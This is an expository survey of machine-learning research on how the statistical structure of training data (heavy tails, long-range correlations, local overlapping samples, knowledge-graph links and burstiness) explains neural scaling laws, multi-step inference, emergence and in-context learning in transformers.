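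Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model learns separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the $k$-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. After the model has learned the first $n$ quanta, its excess loss is proportional to the total share of those still missing:

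$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the exponent for parameters is $\alpha$. For data, the theory assumes that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum. The number of examples of the $n$-th quantum is proportional to $D\,n^{-(\alpha+1)}$, so $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and the exponent for data is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. With $\alpha=0.4$, the exponent for data is about 0.29, and the hundredth quantum is about 630 times rarer than the first, so learning it takes about 630 times as much data.

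Michaud and colleagues built a task with this structure. It had 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits of a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. With subtask frequencies set by $\alpha=0.4$, a small network's average loss fell smoothly, roughly as predicted, while its loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped quickly. The theory can thus explain how sudden gains in particular abilities add up to a smooth curve. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds loosely resemble the fixed number of examples that the theory assumes.

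Real text supports the quanta model less clearly. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens drops suddenly at a certain model size, but on most tokens it improves at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as many quanta contributing to one prediction, which is possible but makes the theory harder to test. They measured an exponent of 0.083 for parameters, after leaving out the largest model because it did not fit the trend. Barkeshli and colleagues included an irreducible loss when they refitted Pythia's results, which nearly doubled the exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* reports that the quanta model usually predicts the parameter exponent well but underestimates the exponent for training steps.

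### Power laws without a heavy tail

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether heavy tails are necessary by using random walks on an Erdős–Rényi graph with 8,192 nodes, 53,292 edges and an average degree of 13. Neither the nodes nor the links had heavy-tailed frequencies. If each link were a quantum, all the quanta would be equally common, and a model should learn them at about the same time. The loss would then drop over a narrow range of data sizes.

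The loss of a two-layer transformer instead followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. These fits had about 7 and 24 times less squared error than the best exponential curves. On the scale-free graph, the exponents were 0.82 and 0.74, so adding a heavy tail barely changed the data exponent.

| Training text | Exponent, parameters | Exponent, data |
|---|---|---|
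| Erdős–Rényi, about 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| The same size, with unequal edge weights | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Scale-free, 8,192 nodes and 49,131 edges | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 50,000 nodes and 2 million edges | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
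| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

A power law in data is less surprising than it may seem. Averaged over all the nodes, a learner that counts transitions has an excess loss of

$$\frac{2E-n}{2D},$$

where $n$ is now the number of nodes. This is a power law with exponent 1 on any graph, and it doesn't depend on how the edges are distributed among the nodes. The numerator works out to about 49,000 for the Erdős–Rényi graph and 45,000 for the scale-free one, once the factor of 2 is taken out. The error of any estimate based on counts shrinks gradually, even when all the items are equally common, and the quanta model leaves this out by treating each item as either learned or not.

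Counting doesn't explain why the transformer's exponent on these two graphs was about 0.75 instead of 1, or why the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters. Barkeshli and colleagues leave both questions open, but suggest that larger models may be easier to optimise, and that power laws could develop in a model's activations even if the data have none. On the largest graph, the exponent for data was above 1. A transformer can beat counting there if it learns that all the edges at a node are equally likely, but the exponent may also be high because the fit covers only a steep part of the curve.

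The last four rows of the table move from simple text to natural text. The exponent for parameters falls by about half, while the one for data changes less. The exponents also depend on the training set-up. With a different rule for scaling the initial weights and learning rates, longer contexts and larger batches, the exponents for natural text became 0.35 and 0.51. They also varied with which part of a curve the team fitted, and the random-graph results required a careful search for good learning rates. The experiments show that learning curves can look like power laws over the ranges tested without heavy tails in the data, but the heavy tail of real text may still affect its learning curve.

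### Learning curves from longer contexts

In natural text, unlike in a random walk, tokens before the last one also help a model predict the next, and this could produce a learning curve of its own. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, proposed that more data lets a model detect correlations between tokens that are further apart. On artificial hierarchical text, the loss fell in steps as deeper representations emerged, and together these steps formed the learning curve.

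Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned this idea into a numerical prediction. They measured how often each pair of tokens occurs $n$ places apart, compared with chance, and found that the strongest correlation falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$ (this $\beta$ describes the text, not the learning curve). In a sample of $P$ tokens, random errors in the counts are of order $1/\sqrt P$. Correlations stand out from this noise up to a distance of

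$$n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The second measurement is how much a longer context helps. If the lowest possible loss with $n$ tokens of context approaches its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$, then a model that uses $n^*$ tokens well has an excess loss proportional to

$$(n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

For the TinyStories collection, $\gamma$ was 0.325 and $\beta$ was 0.88, which gives a learning exponent of 0.185. At these values, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times as long and cuts the excess loss by 35 per cent. For Wikipedia text, $\gamma$ was 0.265 and $\beta$ was 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141.

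Transformers trained from scratch on the two collections had learning curves with about these slopes. The team also plotted the loss for each context length separately, after rescaling the amount of data by $n^{2\beta}$ and the loss by $n^{-\gamma}$. The rescaled curves approximately coincided, which is a more demanding test than matching one slope. There are far too many long contexts to count, so the team had to estimate $\gamma$ from the trained models' losses, and the prediction therefore isn't fully independent of those models. Different architectures gave consistent values of $\gamma$, which suggests that it is mostly a property of the text.

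The derivation assumes that once a model can detect correlations at some distance, it quickly learns to use them. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the remaining errors did shrink faster than the overall loss. On a random walk, a model gains nothing from longer contexts, so its whole learning curve consists of the errors that this theory treats as minor. The results of the two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. This theory also depends on power laws in the data, but they concern the distance between tokens, not the frequencies of words or skills.

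The exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 are much lower than the 0.4 to 0.5 that Barkeshli and colleagues found for natural text, but the numbers aren't directly comparable. Barkeshli and colleagues used different data and shorter contexts, and they subtracted an irreducible loss, which raises the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues include an irreducible loss in their derivation but not in the rescaled curves.

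So far, the theory predicts only the effect of data, for models large enough that their size doesn't limit performance. The tests reached usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. In Wikipedia text, correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, which could change the slope. The formula also may not be a limit for every architecture, since convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, can learn artificial hierarchical text from less data than it predicts.

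## Links between facts and multi-step inference

A longer context helps a model connect two facts only if both are in the same text. Wikipedia's page on France names the country's capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but pages on countries rarely describe the climate of the capital. A model asked about the climate of France's capital must therefore connect the two pages through Paris. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) used this example in *Why think step by step?* to explain why language models often answer better after writing out intermediate steps. They hypothesized that training text covers small, overlapping groups of related things, so a model learns the links within each group directly and can infer other links only by chaining those together.

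### A world seen in small pieces

To test this, they generated data from Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables where each variable's probabilities depend only on the variables with edges pointing to it. Each network had 100 binary variables and 100 random edges. For every network, they wrote a million samples listing variables and their values, such as "X42=1". Each sample covered one variable and its neighbourhood in the graph, with about a fifth of the variables missing at random. They also chose 25 pairs of variables that strongly depended on each other without being neighbours, and made sure that no sample contained both members of a pair.

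A small GPT-2 model, trained from scratch on these samples, then estimated the probability of one variable in a held-out pair given the value of the other. It either answered immediately or first generated other variables and their values. When it generated other variables first, the final estimate was the average of ten attempts.

A chain of three variables shows why the second method can work. Suppose B copies A 90 per cent of the time, C copies B 90 per cent of the time, and A is equally often 0 and 1. If A is 1, C is 1 with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A model that has never seen A and C together may answer 0.5, the overall frequency with which C is 1. If it generates B first, it can use the two links it knows. Even if it has learned each link as 0.86 instead of 0.9, its estimate is $0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76$. Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps reduce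 the error like this on any chain, provided that the training data contain only neighbouring pairs and that the training loss pulls all predictions slightly towards equal probabilities.

In the experiment, the model was clearly more accurate when it generated other variables before answering than when it answered directly. It did about as well with variables it chose itself as with ideal ones supplied by the researchers, while irrelevant variables didn't help. For pairs of variables that had appeared together in training, its direct answers were already almost perfect.

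In one control condition, each sample listed nearly all the variables, and intermediate steps made little difference. In the other, the team took the neighbourhoods from a different network, so the variables in a sample usually had little influence on each other. The model then learned few reliable links, and its estimates stayed close to the overall frequency of each variable. For intermediate steps to help, then, samples have to be small and overlapping, and the variables that appear together have to influence each other.

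Local samples also made training more efficient. With intermediate steps, the model came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on complete samples, including the pairs held out from the others, needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy when answering directly.

Prystawski and colleagues used simple networks that they had selected for strong dependence between distant variables. They also say their results apply less to models that see worked examples of reasoning. Current reasoning models get extra training in writing out steps, so local structure in the training text can only partly explain why the steps help them.

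### Inference without written steps

Models sometimes have to connect facts without writing anything down, which researchers call **implicit reasoning**. The models that found paths in a memorised path-star graph did this with one comparison of vectors, but that graph had only one kind of link. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied chains of two different relations. For example, a model should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964".

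The team generated a random knowledge graph with 2,000 entities and 20 facts about each, called atomic facts. The training data contained all 40,000 atomic facts and some of the two-step facts that follow from them, called inferred facts. The team chose 5 per cent of the atomic facts to appear in training only on their own, never as part of an inferred fact.

An eight-layer transformer trained on 7.2 inferred facts for every atomic fact learned the training data almost perfectly in about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on new two-step questions had not exceeded 9.2 per cent. With further training, it approached 100 per cent after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed generalisation is known as **grokking**.

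The delay depended on the ratio of inferred to atomic facts. With a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7 per cent on new questions before it had finished memorising the training data. Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio did not have this effect, although it also gave the model more training data.

Wang, Yue and colleagues explain this by counting what the model has to store. Let $A$ be the number of atomic facts that take part in chains, and $\phi$ the ratio. A model that memorises everything stores

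$$(1+\phi)\,A$$

facts. A model that looks up the first step and then the second needs at most two copies of the atomic facts, or $2A$. With $A = 38{,}000$ and $\phi = 7.2$, that is about 312,000 facts compared with at most 76,000. Weight decay favours the smaller solution, and its advantage grows with $\phi$ but not with $A$. As this account predicts, stronger weight decay made the model generalise sooner.

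These ratios are high for the graph. Each entity has about 19 usable first steps, each followed by about 19 second steps, so the ratio can't exceed about 19. At a ratio of 7.2, the training data contain 38 per cent of the facts that follow in two steps, and at a ratio of 18 they contain about 95 per cent. Ordinary text probably includes a much smaller share of what it implies.

The model never learned to combine the held-out facts, even after two million training steps, seemingly because it needs a copy of each fact in both its lower and upper layers. Swapping activations between inputs and measuring the effect on the answer showed that the lower layers look up the first fact in a chain and the upper layers look up the second. Training stores a fact in the upper layers only if that fact has come second in a chain. A model can therefore store the fact that Michelle was born in 1964 but be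 unable to use it as the second fact in a chain. Sharing weights across layers, so that both lookups could use one copy, improved the results.

Comparing two entities avoids this problem because the model can look up both facts, such as two people's ages, at once in the same layers. In this task, the transformer also generalised to the set-aside facts, though again only after long training. In a harder version, the training data left out some entities' attributes and gave only comparisons with other entities. The model then compared pairs of these entities with 99.3 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 33 per cent. It had worked out most of the missing values from the comparisons. Whether a model can connect facts thus depends on whether it needs them one after the other and on how many links the text provides.

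### How large a model needs to be

The two-step questions name both relations in the prompt, but a question can also name only the relation that results from combining them. For example, if Ann's father is Bob and Bob's father is Carl, then Carl is Ann's grandfather. To answer a question about Ann's grandfather, a model must have learned the rule that a father's father is a grandfather, as well as the two facts. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, used such questions to find the smallest model that can answer them as well as any larger one.

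They began with a random set of rules, each replacing a chain of two to four relations with a single relation. They then grew a knowledge graph one entity at a time. The rules limited which relations an entity could have, and the algorithm chose the other end of each new link by **preferential attachment**, which favours entities in proportion to the links they already have. This makes the graph scale-free, as real knowledge graphs tend to be. At regular intervals, the algorithm added the facts that followed from the rules. A typical training set had 100,000 facts about 10,000 entities, with 100 relations and 50 rules.

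The team trained transformers with between 0.3 million and 1.3 billion parameters on single facts, then tested them on 1,000 held-out facts that followed from the training data. For each fact, the model had to pick the right entity from ten options.

After long training, the loss on held-out facts fell with model size up to a point and then rose, while the loss on the training facts kept falling. The models had trained for 10,000 steps of 1,024 facts each, or about 100 passes through the training data, and the larger ones had overfitted. A larger model can match the lowest loss if training stops earlier, so size itself does not raise the loss. The team therefore defined the optimal size as the size of the smallest model whose best checkpoint comes close to the lowest loss any model reaches.

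This overfitting seems to conflict with the two-step experiment, in which more training eventually produced generalisation. Two differences between the set-ups could explain this. Wang, Tan and colleagues used no weight decay, so nothing in the loss favoured the smaller solution. Their usual training set also had only half as many deducible facts as atomic ones, far below the ratio of 7.2, so memorising the deducible facts added little to what the model had to memorise.

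The optimal size increased with the number of facts, entities and relations, but hardly changed with the number of rules. To combine these effects in one number, the team defined the **graph search entropy**,

$$H(G) = N_e\,\big(\log_2\lambda + H^r(G)\big),$$

where $N_e$ is the number of entities and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix $A$. The number of different walks of $n$ steps grows roughly as $\lambda^n$. A walker that makes all long walks equally likely therefore creates $\log_2\lambda$ bits of uncertainty about the next entity at every step. The term $H^r(G)$ is the corresponding uncertainty about the next relation. Let $\psi$ be the eigenvector for $\lambda$, scaled to length 1. For a symmetric matrix, the walker spends a share $\psi_i^2$ of its time at entity $i$ and moves from there to $j$ with probability

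$$S_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\psi_j}{\psi_i}.$$

Adding up these probabilities over all the links from $i$ that have relation $r$ gives $q_i(r)$, and then

$$H^r(G) = -\sum_i \psi_i^2 \sum_r q_i(r)\log_2 q_i(r).$$

Suppose each of 10,000 entities has eight links. Then $\lambda = 8$, which contributes 3 bits per entity. If all the links have the same relation, $H^r$ is 0 and the total is 30,000 bits. If each entity's eight links all have different relations, $H^r$ is also 3 and the total is 60,000 bits.

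Across the synthetic graphs, the optimal model size rose roughly linearly with the graph search entropy ($R^2 = 0.85$), by about 124 parameters per bit. In the example, making the relations different would add about 3.7 million parameters. A model of optimal size therefore handles about 0.008 bits per parameter, whereas earlier work found that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Wang, Tan and colleagues point out that the two kinds of entropy measure different things, so this 250-fold difference does not mean that reasoning needs 250 times as many parameters as memory. The new measure can also count the same choice twice. When all eight links have different relations, the relation already determines the next entity, so the walker makes one choice worth 3 bits, but the formula gives 6 bits.

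The team also proved that the optimal size grows in proportion to the graph search entropy. However, the proof assumes much of this result, because it takes as given that the number of coefficients needed to describe the possible answers for an entity grows at most linearly with their entropy. The experimental fit is better evidence, although the team tested only certain model sizes and stopped at 10,000 steps.

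They checked the line against real data using FB15K-237, a sample of the Freebase knowledge base with 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 facts. The optimal size was very close to the line's prediction, which is encouraging, but this is only one graph. The results were cleanest when the team replaced every name with a random number, and the curves were noisier when they wrote the facts as sentences. Names and wording contain clues that a model can use without following any links, and the team expects such clues to reduce the size a model needs. They also caution that the results don't apply directly to training on large text corpora.

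### When separate facts join up

As links are added to a sparse graph, most nodes at first stay in small, separate pieces. Past a certain density of links, many of these pieces merge into one large piece, called the giant component. Physicists call this change **percolation**. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues proposed that percolation can explain why some abilities of language models improve suddenly (*A Percolation Model of Emergence*, 2024).

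Their model concerns objects and properties that can go together in a sentence. Suppose the training text describes a man as walking and as stoic, a lawyer as walking, and a telephone as ringing. In a table $D$ with a 1 for every pair in the text, this is

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0\\ 1&0&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with rows for the man, the lawyer and the telephone and columns for *walk*, *stoic* and *ring*. The text never describes a lawyer as stoic, but a path leads from the lawyer to *walk*, to the man and to *stoic*. The matrix $DD^\top D$ counts such three-link paths, and its entry for the lawyer and *stoic* is 1. No path of any length joins the telephone to *walk*.

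A short calculation gives the density at which paths start to connect much of the graph. Take $n$ objects and $m$ properties, and let each possible link exist with probability $p$. An object has about $pm$ properties, and each of these leads to about $pn$ objects. Every two steps therefore multiply the number of objects reached by $p^2nm$. If this factor is below 1, the search soon dies out, and if it is above 1, the search can spread through a large part of the graph. The threshold is

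$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

which corresponds to about $\sqrt{nm}$ links. For 900 objects and 100 properties, that is 300 of the 90,000 possible links. With 600 links, the giant component contains about 47 per cent of the objects and 94 per cent of the properties. Paths then connect about 44 per cent of all pairs, although the text states fewer than 1 per cent of them.

Lubana and colleagues trained a transformer on an artificial language with 900 objects and 18,000 properties in ten separate classes. The model saw new sentences at every step, so it couldn't improve through repeated exposure to the same ones. It learned the grammar within about 100 steps and which verbs suit which subjects and objects after about 1,000. Its choice of descriptive properties was right just over 10 per cent of the time, about what guessing among ten classes gives. After roughly 10,000 steps, accuracy began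 to climb faster and reached 30 to 35 per cent. The team calculated that memorised pairs could account for an accuracy of at most 20 per cent, so the model must also have accepted combinations it had never seen.

Percolation theory predicts that this turning point scales with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties would require twice as much training. When the team varied the number of properties, the turning point for descriptive properties moved as predicted. The curve's shape also fits the theory, which predicts a bend rather than an instant jump because the giant component grows steadily from almost nothing just above the threshold.

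The results for a second task don't fit. The ability to unscramble descriptive sentences appeared later. The training needed to reach its turning point grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. With twice as many objects, the exponent was close to 2. The team has no explanation for these values, but suggests that the model also has to learn how to unscramble sentences.

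The theory also predicts how the turning point moves more accurately than it predicts when the turning point occurs. With 900 objects and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,000 different pairs. After 10,000 steps, each with a new batch of sentences, the model had probably seen many more. It may need to see a pair several times before that pair counts toward the threshold.

Treating every path as a sign of compatibility works in this language because no links connect different classes. In real text, one story about a walking telephone would connect the telephone to everything that people do. A model would then have to recognise each class as a community. Lubana and colleagues note that the density needed to detect communities in such graphs follows the same square-root rule.

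### Adding the missing links

If a text states too few links between facts, developers can add more to the training data. *Grokking in the wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) applies data augmentation to multi-step questions about the real world. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to teach a model the contents of a small collection of documents. Its method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the important people, places and concepts in a document, then write a new text about each pair, and about many groups of three, explaining how they relate in that document.

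The collection had 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 used them to write 455 million tokens of new text, about 350 times as many. The team continued training Llama 3 8B on the new text and tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions without showing it the documents.

| Training and access to the documents | Questions correct |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no documents | 39.5% |
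| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text, no documents | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, with retrieved passages | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text, with retrieved passages | 62.6% |

Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse. Training on paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose more slowly with the amount of text than it did with EntiGraph, and the team tested paraphrases only up to 38 million tokens. With EntiGraph, accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the quantity of text doubled, and it was still rising at 455 million tokens.

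The comparison with paraphrases suggests that writing about pairs of entities adds something that rewording doesn't, but it doesn't show that the models learned to chain facts. The questions tested reading comprehension, and the team didn't report separate results for those that require combining distant parts of a text. The models could also write out their reasoning before answering.

To explain the gains, Yang, Band and colleagues built a simple model of the process. Each possible link between $V$ entities appears in the source text with probability $\lambda/V$, where $\lambda$ is now the average number of links leading out of an entity. Each round picks two entities, $x$ and $y$, at random. If the source contains a path from $x$ to $y$, the new text states a direct link from $x$ to every entity on that path. The student model memorises every link it reads and infers no others.

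In this model, the new text can never connect two entities without a path between them in the source. For large graphs, the share of pairs that can eventually get a link is

$$C = (1-\rho)^2, \qquad \rho = e^{\lambda(\rho-1)},$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. With 1,000 entities and $\lambda = 2$, the source states only about 0.2 per cent of all possible links, but 63 per cent of pairs have a path. With $\lambda = 3$, it is 88 per cent. If $\lambda$ is below 1, there is no giant component and hardly any pair has a path, so the method has little to work with.

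The model also predicts how knowledge grows. After $t$ rounds, the share of known links is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{V} + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu_k\,(1-a_k)^t\Big),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the share of reachable pairs that a round adds with probability $a_k$. Some pairs come early because they lie on the way to many other entities, while others come only when a round happens to pick them. Growth is therefore fast at first, then slows and finally levels off. A curve of this form closely fits the measured accuracy. That is only modest support, because a sum of many exponentials can fit almost any curve that rises and flattens, and the measured accuracy hadn't levelled off yet.

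In Lubana and colleagues' percolation study, the transformer followed the paths itself, whereas in EntiGraph GPT-4 follows them and the student only has to memorise the result. The gain could therefore come partly from GPT-4 being a stronger model than the student, a concern that Yang (2026) raises in *Continually Self-Improving AI*. Without the documents, GPT-4 scored 51.3 per cent on the questions, less than the student, so GPT-4's prior knowledge of the books is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But GPT-4 read each document while writing about it, and its skill at finding connections may have contributed.

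Yang's thesis also describes a method that doesn't need a stronger teacher model. It finds pairs of similar documents in a training corpus, trains a model to write one document in each pair from the other, and uses that model to generate more text. Training on this text together with the original corpus improved next-token prediction, closing up to 60 per cent of the gap to a model trained with unlimited new documents and the same amount of computation. Links between existing documents can therefore improve training on natural text, although better next-token prediction doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to combine facts from different documents.

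## Repetition and clustering within sequences

If two related texts are in the same context, a model can use the first to predict the second without storing the link between them. How often this helps depends on where words repeat. Suppose a million-word corpus contains this passage:

> Marta Quill bought the ferry in May. The council had refused Marta Quill a loan, so Marta Quill sold her house. In June, Marta Quill reopened the route.

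Suppose the name "Marta Quill" appears four times in one passage of a million-word corpus and nowhere else. The first time the model reads "Marta", it has no basis for predicting "Quill", but the next three times it can copy the surname from earlier in the passage. If the four appearances were instead scattered at random through the corpus, and the model read 1,000 words at a time, the chance that at least two of them shared a context would be about 0.6 per cent. Copying would then almost never help, even though the word frequencies would be the same.

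Researchers call the tendency of items to appear in clusters **burstiness**. Word frequencies roughly follow **Zipf's law**, under which the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ about 1. If a vocabulary of 12,800 words follows this law exactly with $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common words make up 29 per cent of the text, while the word at rank 10,000 appears about once in 100,000 words. Such a word is rare in the training data overall, but a page that contains it may well contain it several times.

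### Handwritten characters in bursts

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these properties lead a transformer to learn from its context. The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

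In a bursty sequence, the character in the final image also appeared three times among the first eight images, so the model could either copy its label or recall it from the weights. A second character also appeared three times, so that the model couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. In the other sequences, the team drew all the images at random. The final character had only about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing earlier, so the model usually had to recall its label.

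Two tests measured which strategy the model had learned. To test in-context learning, the team showed the model four images each of two new characters, and randomly assigned one character the label 0 and the other the label 1. To test in-weights learning, they used characters and labels from training but left the final character out of the context.

When more of the training sequences were bursty, the model learned better from context but recalled labels from its weights less well. The team then kept 90 per cent of the sequences bursty and varied other properties. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and to 12,800 with rotated and mirrored images, also improved learning from context and weakened recall from weights. Each character was rarer in the larger sets, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the model with 1,600 characters had memorised much less even after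 the same number of exposures per character.

In-context learning also improved when each character had several possible labels, with one chosen at random for each sequence. It improved too when the images of a character varied more, which is more surprising because variation makes characters harder to recognise. The variation hurt recall from the weights more than it hurt copying labels from the context.

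In all these experiments, doing better on one test meant doing worse on the other. The model did well on both when the frequencies of 12,800 characters followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. It memorised the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from context. When all the characters were equally common, it learned only from context, and when the distribution was much steeper, it lost that ability. It didn't memorise the rare characters at any exponent. The best exponent was close to that of natural language, but the team cautions that the best value may depend on how the model is trained.

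The data weren't sufficient on their own. Two kinds of recurrent network, with as many layers and parameters as the transformer, never did better than chance on the in-context test.

### When copying beats memory

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains these effects with a model that has two predictors. One stores a label for each item, and the other copies labels from the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the one being labeled. For each input, the model uses whichever predictor has the lower expected error.

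The stored label becomes more reliable with every example. After $n$ examples of an item with $C$ possible labels, its excess loss is at most about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n}.$$

The copying predictor's error doesn't depend on $n$, because it comes from irrelevant items in the context. Suppose there are two possible labels and eight items in the context, one of which has the wrong label. If a matching item can get at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another, the wrong label gets at least $1/(1+7\times7.4)$ of the total weight, and the loss is at least 0.019. The bound on the stored label's excess loss falls below 0.019 after about 130 examples. Copying is therefore better for a rare name like Marta Quill, and memory is better for a common pair like "United" and "States".

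This comparison assumes that an item's label is stable across sequences. If an item has two equally likely labels but keeps the same one within each sequence, a model relying on memory alone can't get its loss on that item below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however many examples it trains on. Copying the label from earlier in the sequence has no such limit, which fits the finding that variable labels favour in-context learning.

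The theory compares the final errors of the two strategies, but a transformer also has to learn them, and the one it learns first can hinder the other. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on random vectors, each with one of two labels. Each context had 100 labelled vectors, including a copy of the vector the model had to label. With far fewer than about 10,000 different vectors in the training data, the model memorised the labels, and with far more it learned to copy the label from the context. Near the threshold, some runs memorised and others copied, with few in between.

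They reproduced this in a simpler model that adds the outputs of a memorising network and a copying mechanism. Let $\beta$ measure how strongly attention favours a matching item, and $w$ how strongly the label found there affects the answer. Early in training, these grow as

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the context and $c_2$ is between 0 and 1. The important term is $c_1$, the average probability that the memorising network gives to the wrong label. It starts near one half and falls towards zero as the network memorises the data, which leaves almost no gradient for copying. More items slow down memorisation, so $c_1$ stays high for long enough that copying can develop. (The earlier study of a transformer that completes pairs of tokens found the same kind of delay.)

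In this account, the model learns to copy because memorising is slow, even if the model has the capacity to memorise everything. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes two thresholds for the variety of the training data, one set by the speed of memorisation and the other by the model's capacity. An experiment's set-up determines which threshold it reveals, so both explanations can be right.

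The factor $1/N$ also means that copying takes longer to learn in long contexts. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured this in a task where a transformer had to recall the partner of a token from a list of pairs. The time before the ability appeared was proportional to

$$N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25},$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the number of pairs thus makes the delay nearly five times as long. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that longer contexts slow learning, and suggests that burstiness helps by bringing related items closer together, as if the context were shorter.

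### In-context learning that fades

Chan, Santoro and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. In-context learning improved, peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the decline.

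The team had expected this decline for data that include non-bursty sequences, which copying can't solve. But in these experiments, copying could solve every sequence. Deeper models didn't prevent the decline. Using 12,800 characters slowed it, and a Zipf exponent of 1 postponed it. More varied images of each character raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Weight decay stopped the decline for as long as the team trained the model, although the model then recalled little or nothing from its weights.

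The effect of weight decay depended on which part of the model the team applied it to. Penalising only the attention layers, which do the copying, didn't stop the decline, but penalising only the MLP layers or the image encoder made the decline smaller. This agrees with Nguyen and Reddy's simulations, in which copying faded when the penalty was stronger on attention than on the memorising network. This doesn't explain why copying also fades without any penalty.

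Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined this case in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. They found that the fully trained model used its weights to choose among the labels in the context. When the correct label was in the context but next to the wrong character, the model chose it over the other label 98.7 per cent of the time, but it did barely better than chance when the correct label was missing.

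This hybrid strategy uses many of the same components as copying. Copying typically relies on an **induction head**, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came next. An induction head needs an attention head in an earlier layer to record, at each position, which item came just before. In the experiment, the first layer initially did this, so the second could find the label that followed a matching character. Later, the first layer's heads attended mostly to their own positions, and the second layer picked out the label that the model had memorised for the character. Giving earlier versions of the model the second-layer weights from the end of training hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very start of training. The slow development of the hybrid strategy therefore helps build the second layer that copying needs, even though the hybrid later replaces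 copying.

Copying lasted when the final image was identical to one in the context rather than another drawing of the same character. This is probably because copying from an imperfect match always leaves some error, which the model can eventually avoid by relying on memory. Repeated names in text are usually exact matches, so this version of the experiment may be closer to language than the original.

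### From characters to text

Several teams have confirmed that burstiness and large numbers of rare items favour in-context learning. The claim that in-context learning trades off against in-weights learning needs more qualification, because Chan, Chen and colleagues also found cases in which both persisted, and the hybrid strategy fits neither category. The benefit of a Zipf exponent of 1 may be partly temporary, since it delayed the decline of in-context learning but did not clearly prevent it.

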